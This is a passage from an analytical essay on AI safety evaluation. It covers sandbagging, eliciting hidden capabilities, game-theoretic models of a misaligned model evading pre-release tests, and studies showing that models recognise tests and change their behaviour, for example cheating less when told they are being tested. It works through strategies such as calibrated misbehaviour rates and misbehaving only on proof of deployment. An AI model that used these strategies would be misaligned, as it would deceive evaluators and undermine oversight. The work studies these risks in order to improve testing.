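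*Generalisation-bounding* elicitation limits what the model itself might do when it meets new inputs in deployment. Here the stand-in is another version of the model, which the evaluator has prompted or trained to perform the dangerous task as well as it can:

the original model's performance in deployment ≤ the elicited model's performance in the test

If the elicited model stays below the danger threshold, so does the original. The evaluator does not have to find the input that would unlock the ability, which avoids the problem of rare triggers, at least for abilities. But the test measures only the elicited model's ability, and the inequality, which says that the original model's ability is no greater, remains an assumption.

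The easier way to support it is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. This training tends to remove underperformance that appears across all tasks, such as that caused by reluctance to do harm. It may not remove sandbagging that occurs only on a few important tests, so the developer must argue separately that such sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence: the model cannot work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and its strengths and weaknesses look normal.

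The first kind is getting weaker. Redwood Research thought the models of its time could barely reason in this way, but by the time of the audit, frontier models had many of the skills that sandbagging requires. The third did badly in the audit, where Cedar looked normal and Maple did not.

The alternative is to train the model on the dangerous task, as the auditors did. This requires three premises:

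1. If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it also holds back on the training tasks.
2. Holding back earns it a worse result in training.
3. Training then removes the behaviour, on the test tasks as well.

The first can fail, as it did with Oak, whose hacking score did not change after training on other tasks. Splitting the tasks at random offers only limited protection. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, and the model performs below its ability on only one of the ten. That task has a 50% chance of being in the test set, in which case the training will not have included it.

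The second premise depends on the quality of the demonstrations or of the grading. If a model can do better than its demonstrators, imitating them may count as success while its better performance stays hidden. This can happen even if the model is not superhuman overall. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to work like a person might do worse than one that used its own approach.

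A plausible argument for the third premise is that a model that sandbags takes an extra step, roughly "this is a test, so I should do badly", and training can improve the result by removing that step. This should take few examples, just as it takes few to stop a model refusing requests. The audit fits this argument well. Still, holding back very rarely would barely affect a model's performance in training, so the behaviour could survive. Redwood Research also suggests that a model may have abilities that no training run directly produced, such as learning on the job over a month, and that further training might not bring them out. It worries more about these ordinary failures than about a model deliberately interfering with its own training, which it considers more speculative.

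### How far two models can support the premises

The audit's main positive result rests on two models. By the zero-failure bound, two successes out of two are compatible with a method that fails up to 78% of the time. Adding the two underperforming models from the practice game, on which the auditors had already checked the method, lowers that to 53%. Even that figure is too optimistic, because all four models came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and can hardly count as independent trials. Only one team of auditors took part. One good counterexample is enough to show that detection can fail, so the experiment is much better evidence for that than for the claim that removal will succeed.

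All the tasks had clear right answers, so the auditors could find a correct demonstration and measure the improvement. That is hard to do for open-ended research. Where people can at least recognise good work, reinforcement learning could replace demonstrations. But it can only reward what the model tries, so it won't work if the model never makes a good attempt.

A password-locked model is also a crude substitute for one that underperforms strategically. The builders trained the underperformance in directly, so their models had no need to reason about whether to hold back. A model that did reason about it might be easier to catch, because it could reveal the plan in its written reasoning, or its abilities might be harder to elicit, because it could adapt to the training. Later models built to resist training have partly succeeded. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026)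 reports that some of its models withstood reinforcement learning but quickly recovered the ability when trained on correct examples. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) also reports partial resistance to further training. For now, the upper bound is most credible where people can demonstrate the dangerous task correctly, and least credible where a model might be better at it than any available demonstrator.

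## Testing a model that cannot tell the test from real use

The auditors in the sandbagging experiment tried to recover the capabilities a model was hiding. When the concern is how a model will behave rather than what it can do, an evaluator could also leave the model unchanged and make the test look exactly like real use. A model that would misbehave in deployment then risks misbehaving in front of the evaluator.

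The simplest case is the coding assistant that Kovařík and colleagues use as their example. A company releases it only if 1,000 tests show no insecure code, and users then run it 10,000 times.

### An assistant that chooses its misbehaviour rate

A misaligned assistant that wrote insecure code at a fixed rate of 1% would almost certainly fail these tests. One that recognised the tests would always pass them and could then write insecure code in all 10,000 uses. An assistant that could not recognise the tests might still take them into account.

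Now suppose that the tests mirror real use perfectly and that the assistant remembers nothing from one input to the next. It can't save its misbehaviour for deployment, so it has to pick a single misbehaviour rate, d, and apply it everywhere. Say that each insecure program in real use is worth 1 to it and each secure one 0, and that it also gets 0 if the company doesn't release it. Its expected payoff is the chance of passing multiplied by the number of insecure programs it then writes:

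(1 − d)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000d

A higher d means more insecure programs after release but a smaller chance of release. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − d = 1,000d, so the best rate is 1/1,001. The assistant then has about a 37% chance of passing, and if it is released, it writes about 10 insecure programs.

With N tests, the best rate is 1/(N + 1):

| Tests | Misbehaviour rate | Chance of passing | Insecure programs in 10,000 uses after release |
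|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 101 | 37% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 37% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 | 37% | 1 |

The assistant lowers its rate of misbehaviour as the test gets longer, so that it averages about one misbehaviour per test. Its chance of completing the test without misbehaving approaches 1/e, or 36.8%. Lengthening the test therefore reduces the harm the assistant does without making it more likely to be caught.

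A clean record therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.37, so an evaluator who started at 50% ends at 27%, whether the test had 100 tasks or 10,000. The zero-failure bound still holds, because a thousand clean tests support the claim that the rate is below 0.3%, and the true rate is 0.1%. The company can conclude that the assistant rarely writes insecure code, but it has learned little about whether the assistant is aligned.

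Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from this that a large enough test can make the harm as small as one likes. The calculation does not hold if the model sometimes recognises deployment or can do harm that the evaluator doesn't notice.

### Screening and disciplining

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a more general game, in which the evaluator also has something to gain from release. After the tests there is one real task, with these payoffs:

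| Outcome | Evaluator | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Release, and the model behaves well | G | −1 |
| Release, and the model misbehaves | −1 | R |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

G is the value of a good result compared with the harm of a bad one. R is the misaligned model's gain from misbehaving compared with its loss from behaving well. An aligned model has the same payoffs as the evaluator, so it always behaves well. The misaligned model would rather stay unreleased than work for the evaluator, an assumption Chen and colleagues chose as a worst case.

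A player in a game has imperfect recall if it forgets what it knew or did earlier. An evaluator can impose this on a model by running identical copies from the same starting state, some in tests and one in deployment. The model knows the rules, including how many tests there are, but not which task it is facing. Chen and colleagues add that running a system repeatedly with altered memories may be unethical if AI systems turn out to have welfare.

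A model's uncertainty about whether a task is a test helps the evaluator in two ways. Through *screening*, a misaligned model sometimes misbehaves in a test and reveals its misalignment. Through *disciplining*, a misaligned model that passes the test still sometimes behaves well in deployment, because it has to choose its behaviour without knowing whether it is being tested.

Suppose the evaluator releases the model only after a perfect record. If the misaligned model behaves well with probability p on each task, it passes N tests with probability pᴺ. After release, it expects (1 − p)R − p, which equals R − (R + 1)p. It therefore maximises

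pᴺ × [R − (R + 1)p]

The derivative is zero when NR = (N + 1)(R + 1)p, so the best probability of behaving well is

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

### Why more tests now catch the model

For R = 99, the second fraction is 0.99. With 100 tests, the model behaves well 98.0% of the time and has about a 13.5% chance of passing. With 1,000 tests, it behaves well 98.9% of the time and has about a 0.0016% chance of passing, or 1 in 63,000.

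The coding assistant could keep its chance of passing at 37% by misbehaving ever more rarely. This model won't go below a rate of 1%, because release would then be worth less to it than staying unreleased. A thousand tests therefore contain at least ten misbehaviours on average. The formula shows the same thing, since the chance of passing is the product of two factors:

[N/(N + 1)]ᴺ × [R/(R + 1)]ᴺ

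As N grows, the left factor falls from one half and levels off near 37%. The right factor falls towards zero, but slowly if R is large. With R = 99, about 360 tests bring the chance of passing below 1%. With R = 9,999, it takes about 36,000.

An evaluator has no way of knowing R, and tiny differences in what the model wants change the outcome completely. To compare the two games, let misbehaving be worth 1 in both. R = 99 then means that behaving well is worth −1/99, against 0 for the coding assistant. Kovařík and colleagues' formula also covers positive values, and for 1,000 tests the results are:

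| Value of behaving well | Misbehaviour rate | Chance of passing | Misbehaviours in 10,000 uses after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0101 | 1.1% | 0.0016% | 110 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 61% | 5 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The last row agrees with a result in Chen and colleagues' appendix. If a misaligned model even slightly prefers behaving well to staying unreleased, enough tests will make it behave well all the time. It will then pass every test and do no harm, though it will still be misaligned.

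Nobody can measure a model's preferences to within a thousandth, so an evaluator can't tell which row applies, but testing can still limit the average harm. Multiplying the last two columns gives that average, including cases in which the model fails the test and so does no harm. The largest product is 3.7 misbehaviours, in the row where behaving well is worth 0. No other fixed rate of misbehaviour gives a higher average, because the rate that best satisfies those preferences is the one that maximises this product. So if a model behaves the same way in tests and in use, and the evaluator notices every misbehaviour in the test, 1,000 tests limit the average harm in 10,000 uses to 3.7 misbehaviours, whatever the model's preferences.

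### What the evaluator gains by committing

The analysis so far has assumed that the evaluator fixes the number of tests and the release rule in advance and cannot depart from them later. Game theorists call this assumption commitment. How much it matters depends on the payoffs.

Releasing a misaligned model is worthwhile for the evaluator if pG − (1 − p) is at least zero, or equivalently if p is at least 1/(G + 1). Release is worthwhile for the model only if p is at most R/(R + 1). Some values of p make release strictly better than no release for both sides only if R is greater than 1/G. With R = 99, such values exist unless one bad result counts as much as 99 or more good ones.

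If there are none, the best the evaluator can do is release every aligned model and reject every misaligned one. With a prior probability π of misalignment, this "perfect screening" is worth (1 − π)G on average. Chen and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that an evaluator who can commit gets arbitrarily close to this value by running enough tests and releasing only a model that passes all of them.

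If there are such values, Proposition 1 shows that commitment can earn the evaluator even more, by making misaligned models useful. The evaluator announces that it will release any model that behaves well in slightly less than a share R/(R + 1) of the tests. When there are many tests, a model just above the cutoff almost always passes and one just below it almost always fails, so the misaligned model settles just above it. The evaluator's payoff approaches

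(1 − π)G + π(RG − 1)/(R + 1)

With R = 99, G = 1 and even odds, the evaluator's expected payoff is 0.99, compared with 0.5 for perfect screening. But the evaluator gets this higher payoff by releasing models that, if misaligned, will misbehave about 1% of the time. This makes sense only if the benefit of a good result is as large as the harm from a bad one, which is hard to believe for confidential government software, for example.

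Without commitment, the evaluator chooses whatever is best for it after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues look for equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Proposition 2 shows that if no value of p suits both sides, the outcome is nearly the same as with commitment. The evaluator would lose by releasing a model it has caught, so it has no reason to break its rule, and screening still approaches perfection with many tests.

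When some values of p suit both sides, the evaluator has a reason to ignore the test results. If the misaligned model behaved well often enough to be worth releasing, the evaluator would release it whatever the tests showed, and the model would then have no reason to behave well. In the equilibrium Chen and colleagues describe, the model behaves well with probability exactly 1/(G + 1), at which the evaluator neither gains nor loses by releasing it. The evaluator's payoff can't exceed (1 − π)G in any equilibrium, but it can reach that with a finite number of tests.

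For R = 99 and G = 1, two tests are enough. The evaluator always releases the model after two good results, and releases it with a probability of 96% after a good result followed by a bad one. A misaligned model then behaves well half the time and is released 49% of the time. The evaluator gets the same payoff as under perfect screening, even though about half of the misaligned models still reach the public.

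### A model that remembers its tests

Suppose instead that the model keeps its memory. If it knows there will be 1,000 tests, it can count them and misbehave only after the last one, so the tests are useless. To prevent this, the evaluator can draw the number of tests at random and keep it secret.

Proposition 4 shows that with commitment this works as well as wiping the memory, given enough tests. To screen, the evaluator could choose any number of tests from 0 to 999 with equal probability. Waiting gives the misaligned model no better chance of misbehaving on the real task, and the model risks behaving well on that task in the meantime. Its best choice is therefore to misbehave immediately, and the evaluator catches it 99.9% of the time. To discipline the model, the evaluator raises the probability that a task is the real one by a factor of (R + 1)/R from each task to the next. The model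 then prefers to wait, and misbehaves only on the last possible task. For R = 99, the chance that the last possible task is the real one approaches 1% as the maximum number of tests grows.

According to Proposition 5, the benefit of testing disappears without commitment. After the largest possible number of tests, the next task must be real, so a misaligned model that can count will misbehave on it. The evaluator will release a model at that point only if it is confident enough that the model is aligned. Chen and colleagues argue that the tests cannot have raised its confidence, because good behaviour leaves the probability of misalignment at π and a single misbehaviour raises it to 1. The evaluator does just as well by deciding without testing, which is worth the larger of 0 and (1 − π)G − π.

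Their propositions give the evaluator these best payoffs, some of which it only approaches as the number of tests grows:

| Model's memory | Payoffs | With commitment | Without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiped | R ≤ 1/G | Perfect screening | Perfect screening |
| Wiped | R > 1/G | Maximal disciplining | Same payoff as perfect screening |
| Intact | R ≤ 1/G | Perfect screening | No better than the prior |
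| Intact | R > 1/G | Maximal disciplining | No better than the prior |

But the argument for Proposition 5 has a gap. Good behaviour leaves the probability at π only if a misaligned model would certainly have behaved well too. If it sometimes misbehaves in tests, passing them is evidence of alignment. A small example shows that this can happen in equilibrium.

Suppose G and R are both 1, the model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and the evaluator can run at most one test. The evaluator releases the model untested with probability 1/3. Otherwise it runs the test and releases the model only if the model behaves well. A misaligned model behaves well on its first task with probability 1/3, and misbehaves on the second task if it gets one.

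- On the first task, misbehaving is worth 1/3 × 1 to the misaligned model. Behaving well is worth 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 1, which is also 1/3.
- Releasing the model untested is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (1/3 − 2/3) to the evaluator, or 1/3. Testing first is worth 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 1/3, which is again 1/3.

Neither side has committed to anything, and neither can gain by changing its behaviour. The evaluator gets 1/3, although by Proposition 5 it should get 0. With up to three tests, an equilibrium of the same kind gives 0.47, close to the 0.5 that perfect screening would give. The proposition is therefore too strong as stated, but tests are worthless if the model can count them and knows how many there will be. An evaluator who can keep the number of tests unpredictable may need commitment less than Chen and colleagues conclude.

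### Whether developers keep such promises

Chen and colleagues consider commitment a much weaker assumption when the evaluator can wipe the model's memory. The evaluator then only has to commit to refusing a model that it would gain by releasing, whereas with the model's memory intact it may have to commit to releasing a model at a moment when a misaligned one would certainly misbehave. Refusing is certainly the safer promise, but it is less clear that it is easier to keep, since a company that has spent heavily on a model and has close competitors has strong reasons to release it.

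Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in the first version of its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

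Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have better safety measures. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders consider the change a broken commitment, and some have concluded that such pledges are worth nothing.

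The old pledge doesn't match the game exactly, because it concerned missing protections and no model had failed a test for misalignment. But it shows how far a developer can bind itself by policy. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Because the company can rewrite the policy when it becomes burdensome, the policy is not a commitment in Chen and colleagues' sense.

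Anthropic's argument about competitors also changes the payoffs in the game. Chen and colleagues set the value of no release at 0 for the evaluator. But even a careful developer may believe that holding back would achieve little because a less careful rival would take its place. If so, no release has a negative value for it, say −k, and it will release a misaligned model that behaves well with a probability of at least (1 − k)/(G + 1). With G = 1 and k = 0.5, the required probability falls from 50% to 25%. If k is 1 or more, the developer will release even a model that always misbehaves.

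Companies sometimes hold back without a binding promise. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. The company described the postponement as a precaution rather than a response to a particular risk. The postponement is evidence that Anthropic will accept costly delays, but it would do little to change a model's behavior in the game, because the model has to expect before the test that failing will prevent its release.

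A law could create that expectation more reliably. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory testing and regulators who can block releases. Such a regulator would gain less from a release than the developer would, so it would have less reason to break its own rule. It might still yield to political pressure or to the same worry about rivals in other countries.

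### How good a strategist the model has to be

The formula for p assumes a model that knows the rules, calculates the best probability and sticks to it. But an agent with imperfect recall can make a sensible plan and then have reasons to depart from it while carrying it out. Economists have discussed this since 1997 through the example of an absent-minded driver, who can't remember which motorway exits he has already passed.

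With one test and R = 99, a model that plans ahead would behave well with probability 49.5%. Suppose a model instead decides afresh each time it faces a task, weights each situation by how often it would find itself there, and also treats its present choice as settling what all its copies do. This effectively counts the same consideration twice, and the model would behave well only about 41% of the time. Chen and colleagues rule out such models by assuming time consistency, meaning that the model still prefers its original plan when it faces a task. They suggest that developers might one day be able to choose how a model reasons about such situations, and could even make it inconsistent on purpose.

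Current language models probably don't calculate misbehaviour rates to three decimal places. Kovařík and colleagues answer this kind of doubt by arguing that selection can produce behaviour that looks strategic without any reasoning behind it. Some weeds, for example, have come to resemble crops because farmers pulled out the ones that didn't. That is a fair point, but selection takes many generations to adjust behaviour so finely. A developer that tests a few models a year would not apply nearly enough selection to bring a model's misbehaviour rate to 1 in 1,001, though automated testing during training might.

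The assumption matters less for the limit of 3.7 misbehaviours, which holds for any fixed rate, so a model that reasons badly can only do less harm on average. The cutoff rule is much more fragile because it relies on a misaligned model understanding that it must behave well in nearly 99% of tasks and choosing to do so. A model that misunderstood the rule would fail the test, so the evaluator would lose the benefit of a disciplined model but would not put a worse one into use.

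What the model expects to happen after a failure also matters. Chen and colleagues mention that a misaligned model may be less disciplined if it expects the developer to train and release another with similar aims. The game is easy to extend to this case. If failing is worth v to the model instead of 0, the best probability of behaving well becomes

p = N/(N + 1) × (R − v)/(R + 1)

With R = 99 and v = 49, the model behaves well at most half the time, rather than close to 99% of the time. It is much easier to catch, but the threat of rejection no longer improves its behaviour much. A developer who quickly replaces every failed model with a close relative therefore makes its own test a weaker deterrent.

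The task must also meet three conditions, which Chen and colleagues list: the evaluator can simulate it convincingly, the evaluator can judge the result, and the result matters only in deployment. They suspect that the most valuable tasks, which involve long plans carried out in the world, may be the hardest to simulate and judge. Their example of a task that is easy to judge, proving an important mathematical conjecture, may fail the third condition, because a correct proof would be just as valuable if the model wrote it during a test.

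### Tests that both sides benefit from

Disciplining benefits a misaligned model as well as the evaluator. Suppose R = 99 and G = 1, and the evaluator runs many tests and releases any model that behaves well in at least 95% of them. A misaligned model that stays close to this cutoff gets a payoff of about 4 from release, and the evaluator gets about 0.9. If there were no test and both knew in advance that the model was misaligned, the model would always misbehave, so the evaluator would refuse to release it and both would get 0.

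The two sides could reach a similar result without a test if the model could commit to behaving well, but it would then have to give up a gain of R + 1, or 100, every time it behaved well. With the test, the evaluator must instead keep a promise to refuse a model that has just missed the cutoff. This means giving up about nine tenths of the value of one good result, a smaller sacrifice relative to the evaluator's own stakes. On this view, a test is useful to the extent that it lets people rely on weaker promises, and its value depends on what alternatives are available, such as penalties, a reputation to protect or an outside regulator.

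The bargain works only with a model that has enough to gain from release. If R is 1, a misaligned model gains no more from misbehaving than it loses by behaving well, and under the perfect-record rule it behaves well at most half the time. Ten tests then catch it with probability above 99.9%.

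## Testing a model that can sometimes tell

A model may get hints about whether a task is a test, such as a practice server that looks too tidy or a request that seems too contrived. In the formal analyses, testing can still work when the model gets many such hints, but it fails when the model is sometimes certain that it is in real use.

### Clues that leave some doubt

Chen and colleagues add clues to their release game, in which a misaligned model gains R by misbehaving in real use and loses 1 by behaving well there. Before each task, the model sees one of a finite number of clues. The chance of each clue may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the model can learn something from a clue about how it behaved in earlier tests. The evaluator commits to releasing the model only after a perfect record.

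According to Proposition 3, enough tests will still catch a misaligned model almost every time if every clue appears in any given test with a probability above some fixed ε > 0. This ε must stay the same however many tests there are.

This condition allows clues that prove to the model that it is in a test. It rules out clues that appear only in real use, because they would prove that the tests are over. It also rules out clues that come ever closer to proving this as the number of tests grows.

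The proof has three steps:

1. If the model behaved well with a probability above R/(R + 1) after every clue, it would lose by being released. So there is at least one clue after which it misbehaves with a probability of at least 1/(R + 1).
2. That clue also appears in each test with a probability above ε, whatever happened before.
3. Each test therefore has a chance of more than ε/(R + 1) of showing misbehaviour. With enough tests, the evaluator will almost certainly see some.

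A misaligned model's chance of passing all N tests is thus below (1 − ε/(R + 1))ᴺ. This bound falls to zero as N grows, but it can fall slowly. With R = 99 and ε = 1%, it takes about 46,000 tests to drop below 1%.

An evaluator can often catch a model even when the model is quite good at guessing whether it is being tested. Chen and colleagues also consider a case with two clues, "this looks like a test" and "this looks like real use". Suppose each clue is right 90% of the time, R is 99 and there are 1,000 tests. The model's best strategy is to behave well whenever a task looks like a test, and to misbehave about 2% of the time when it looks like real use. A tenth of the tests look like real use, so the evaluator has an 88% chance of catching the model.

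### When real use sometimes proves itself

Kovařík and colleagues consider what happens when the condition fails. In their example, an input is either uninformative or conclusive. A conclusive input contains something that could appear only in a test or only in real use. Let t be the probability that a test input is conclusive, and u the probability that an input from real use is.

A misaligned model behaves well when it has proof of a test and misbehaves when it has proof of real use. It only has to choose p, its probability of behaving well when it has no proof. It then passes a single test with probability t + (1 − t)p, and its expected payoff is

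[t + (1 − t)p]ᴺ × [R − (1 − u)(R + 1)p]

Chen and colleagues derive the best choice in an appendix:

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1) × 1/(1 − u) − 1/(N + 1) × t/(1 − t)

When the model has no proof, it always behaves well if this value is above 1 and never does if it is below 0.

Suppose that R is 99, tests never contain proof (t = 0), and one real task in twenty does (u = 5%). The formula then gives these results:

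| Tests | Behaves well without proof | Evaluator catches it | Misbehaves in real use if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 52% | 26% |
| 10 | 95% | 42% | 10% |
| 20 | 99% | 14% | 6% |
| 24 or more | 100% | 0% | 5% |

As the number of tests rises towards 24, the model behaves better in real use but becomes harder to catch. From 24 tests on, it misbehaves only when it has proof that it is in real use, and further tests don't change its behaviour. An evaluator who ran 1,000 tests would see no misbehaviour and calculate an upper bound of 0.3% on its rate, while the true rate in real use would be 5%.

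Waiting is worthwhile because the model gains 99 on 5% of real tasks and loses 1 on the other 95%, which averages to a gain of 4. In general, waiting is worthwhile if u is greater than 1/(R + 1). Chen and colleagues show that screening with many tests approaches perfection only if u is below that value. The limit is 1% for R = 99 but 1 in 10,000 for R = 9,999, so a model with more to gain from misbehaving can benefit from waiting even when proof is rarer.

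In the game without clues, enough tests would make even a model with milder preferences harmless, if it slightly prefers behaving well to staying unreleased. But if the model can sometimes see proof that it has been released, it will still pass every test and then misbehave whenever that proof appears.

### When tests often prove themselves

Now suppose the opposite, that 90% of tests contain proof and real tasks never do, with R still at 99. The model can recognise most tests, but it cannot confirm that it is in real use. Its best opportunity to misbehave is an input without proof.

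With five tests, an average of only 0.5 lack proof that they are tests, and the real task never contains such proof. A task without proof is therefore quite likely to be real, so the model always misbehaves when it sees none. The evaluator catches it 41% of the time with five tests and 61% with nine.

With more tests, the model has to be more careful, because a larger share of the inputs without proof are tests. When there are 100 tests, it behaves well on 89% of such inputs and the evaluator catches it 67% of the time. With 1,000 tests, these figures rise to 98% and 86%. Ten thousand of these tests are about as effective as 1,000 that the model can never recognise, because it has a reason to misbehave on only a tenth of them.

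If a model recognises nine tests out of ten, evaluators need about ten times as many tests. But testing can become useless for catching misalignment if the model recognises real use one time in twenty. Kovařík and colleagues draw the same contrast without these numbers, and conclude that whether more tests help depends on substantive assumptions about what the model can observe.

### Can models recognise a test?

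The most direct way to find out whether models can tell tests from real conversations is to ask them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench*, a benchmark from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute. They gave models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real conversations, each followed by a question such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. For each model, they chose up to five questions that best brought out its ability to tell the difference. They scored each transcript by the share of those questions on which the model classified it as a test.

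The reported AUROC is the probability that a test gets a higher score than a real conversation, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5. Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

An AUROC of 0.89 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.53 between the two sets of transcripts. If tests and real conversations were equally common, the model could guess correctly at least 76% of the time. The game without clues assumes that tests imitate real conversations perfectly, and these tests fall far short of that.

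But AUROC does not measure the quantity that Proposition 3 depends on. The model whose clues were right 90% of the time would have an AUROC of 0.90, yet 1,000 tests would catch it 88% of the time. The model with proof of real use one time in twenty would have an AUROC of 0.525, and the same tests would never catch it. A developer that wanted evidence about u would have to look for real conversations that the model can distinguish from every test, even if they are very rare.

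Li and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. In one experiment, models classified real conversations as tests 41% of the time on average when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies, and 60% when a Gemini model had. It is encouraging that models evidently mistake real use for testing quite often, but these averages could still hide a small share of conversations that leave no doubt. On some benchmarks, by contrast, three recent models gave an average score above 0.83. Together, the averages look more like the example in which tests often contain proof that they are tests.

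The researchers treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. That limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test. A model that sandbagged on this benchmark would appear not to recognise tests.

A probe can check whether a model contains information that distinguishes test prompts from real ones, without asking the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes separated the two in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the information is present inside these models, but not that they use it.

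### Do models say so?

Developers commonly measure how often a model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. Li and colleagues cite an increase from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that stated awareness was significantly higher in the later Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

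Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a more recent study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved on a safety test and in similar real tasks. The real tasks came from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Depending on the model, mentions of a test appeared in the models' reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real runs.

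At least 16% of test runs therefore contained no such statement. If the model had no proof that it was being tested in those runs, 1,000 tests would provide as much evidence as about 160 to 430 tests that it could not recognise. That estimate is generous, because a model can notice a test without writing that down. Li and colleagues point out that models which do not write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but do not clearly behave as if they were unaware of them.

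Different measures can also disagree about the same model. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, describes how Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 stated its awareness of being tested more often than recent models did, while data from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seems to have trusted the first result.

In 2025 Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios meant to tempt it into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. The model had often written that it was in a test, and Anthropic said it expected the model to recognise the scenarios even when it didn't say so (quoted in Willison, 2025). The formal results support that decision, because a clean record on tests that the model always recognises would not change the odds that it behaves well in general rather than only in tests.

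### Do models act on it?

Recognising a test affects the result only if the model also behaves differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and co-authors that models' statements about being in a test have little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and co-authors, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

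The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test and see what changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a honeypot, a task that tempts the model to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

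At a cheating rate of 34%, the chance that ten independent runs include no cheating is less than 2%. At 7%, it is 48%. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It still shows that results from older models may not apply to newer ones.

Anthropic has looked for the same link inside its models. cheema (2026) summarises the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

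An evaluator needs to know the direction and size of the change in behaviour to correct a test result. These percentages give neither, and cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing few or no estimates of either.

Models can also do worse in a test than in real use, the opposite of what the game assumes. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, all six models did so, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models seem to have misjudged what was being tested and tried to pass a different test. The test measured whether models respect warnings, and runs in which the model guessed this succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for runs in which it thought it should resist malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

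### Which remedies change which term

In the example with conclusive inputs, a remedy can reduce t, the chance that a test proves itself, or u, the chance that real use does. With R = 99 and 1,000 tests, the effects are very different:

| Change | Evaluator catches the model before | After |
|---|---|---|
| t falls from 90% to 50%, with u = 0 | 86% | 99.8% |
| t falls from 90% to 50%, with u = 5% | 0% | 0% |
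| u falls from 5% to 0.5%, with t = 0 | 0% | 99.8% |

Making tests more realistic mainly reduces t. Developers can remove made-up data, inconsistent replies from tools and obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain response. OpenAI lists all three as signs that its stronger models notice. The benefit may not last, as OpenAI warns that an environment that looks real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Improving the format may also help less with larger models if they rely more on context, as the title of *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) states.

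Building tests from real usage can reduce both terms. If a clue in users' messages previously appeared only in real use, copying those messages into tests means the model can no longer use the clue to rule out a test. To satisfy Proposition 3, the evaluator has to include every such clue often enough, and keep doing so as the number of tests grows. Records of past use don't contain clues that first appear after release.

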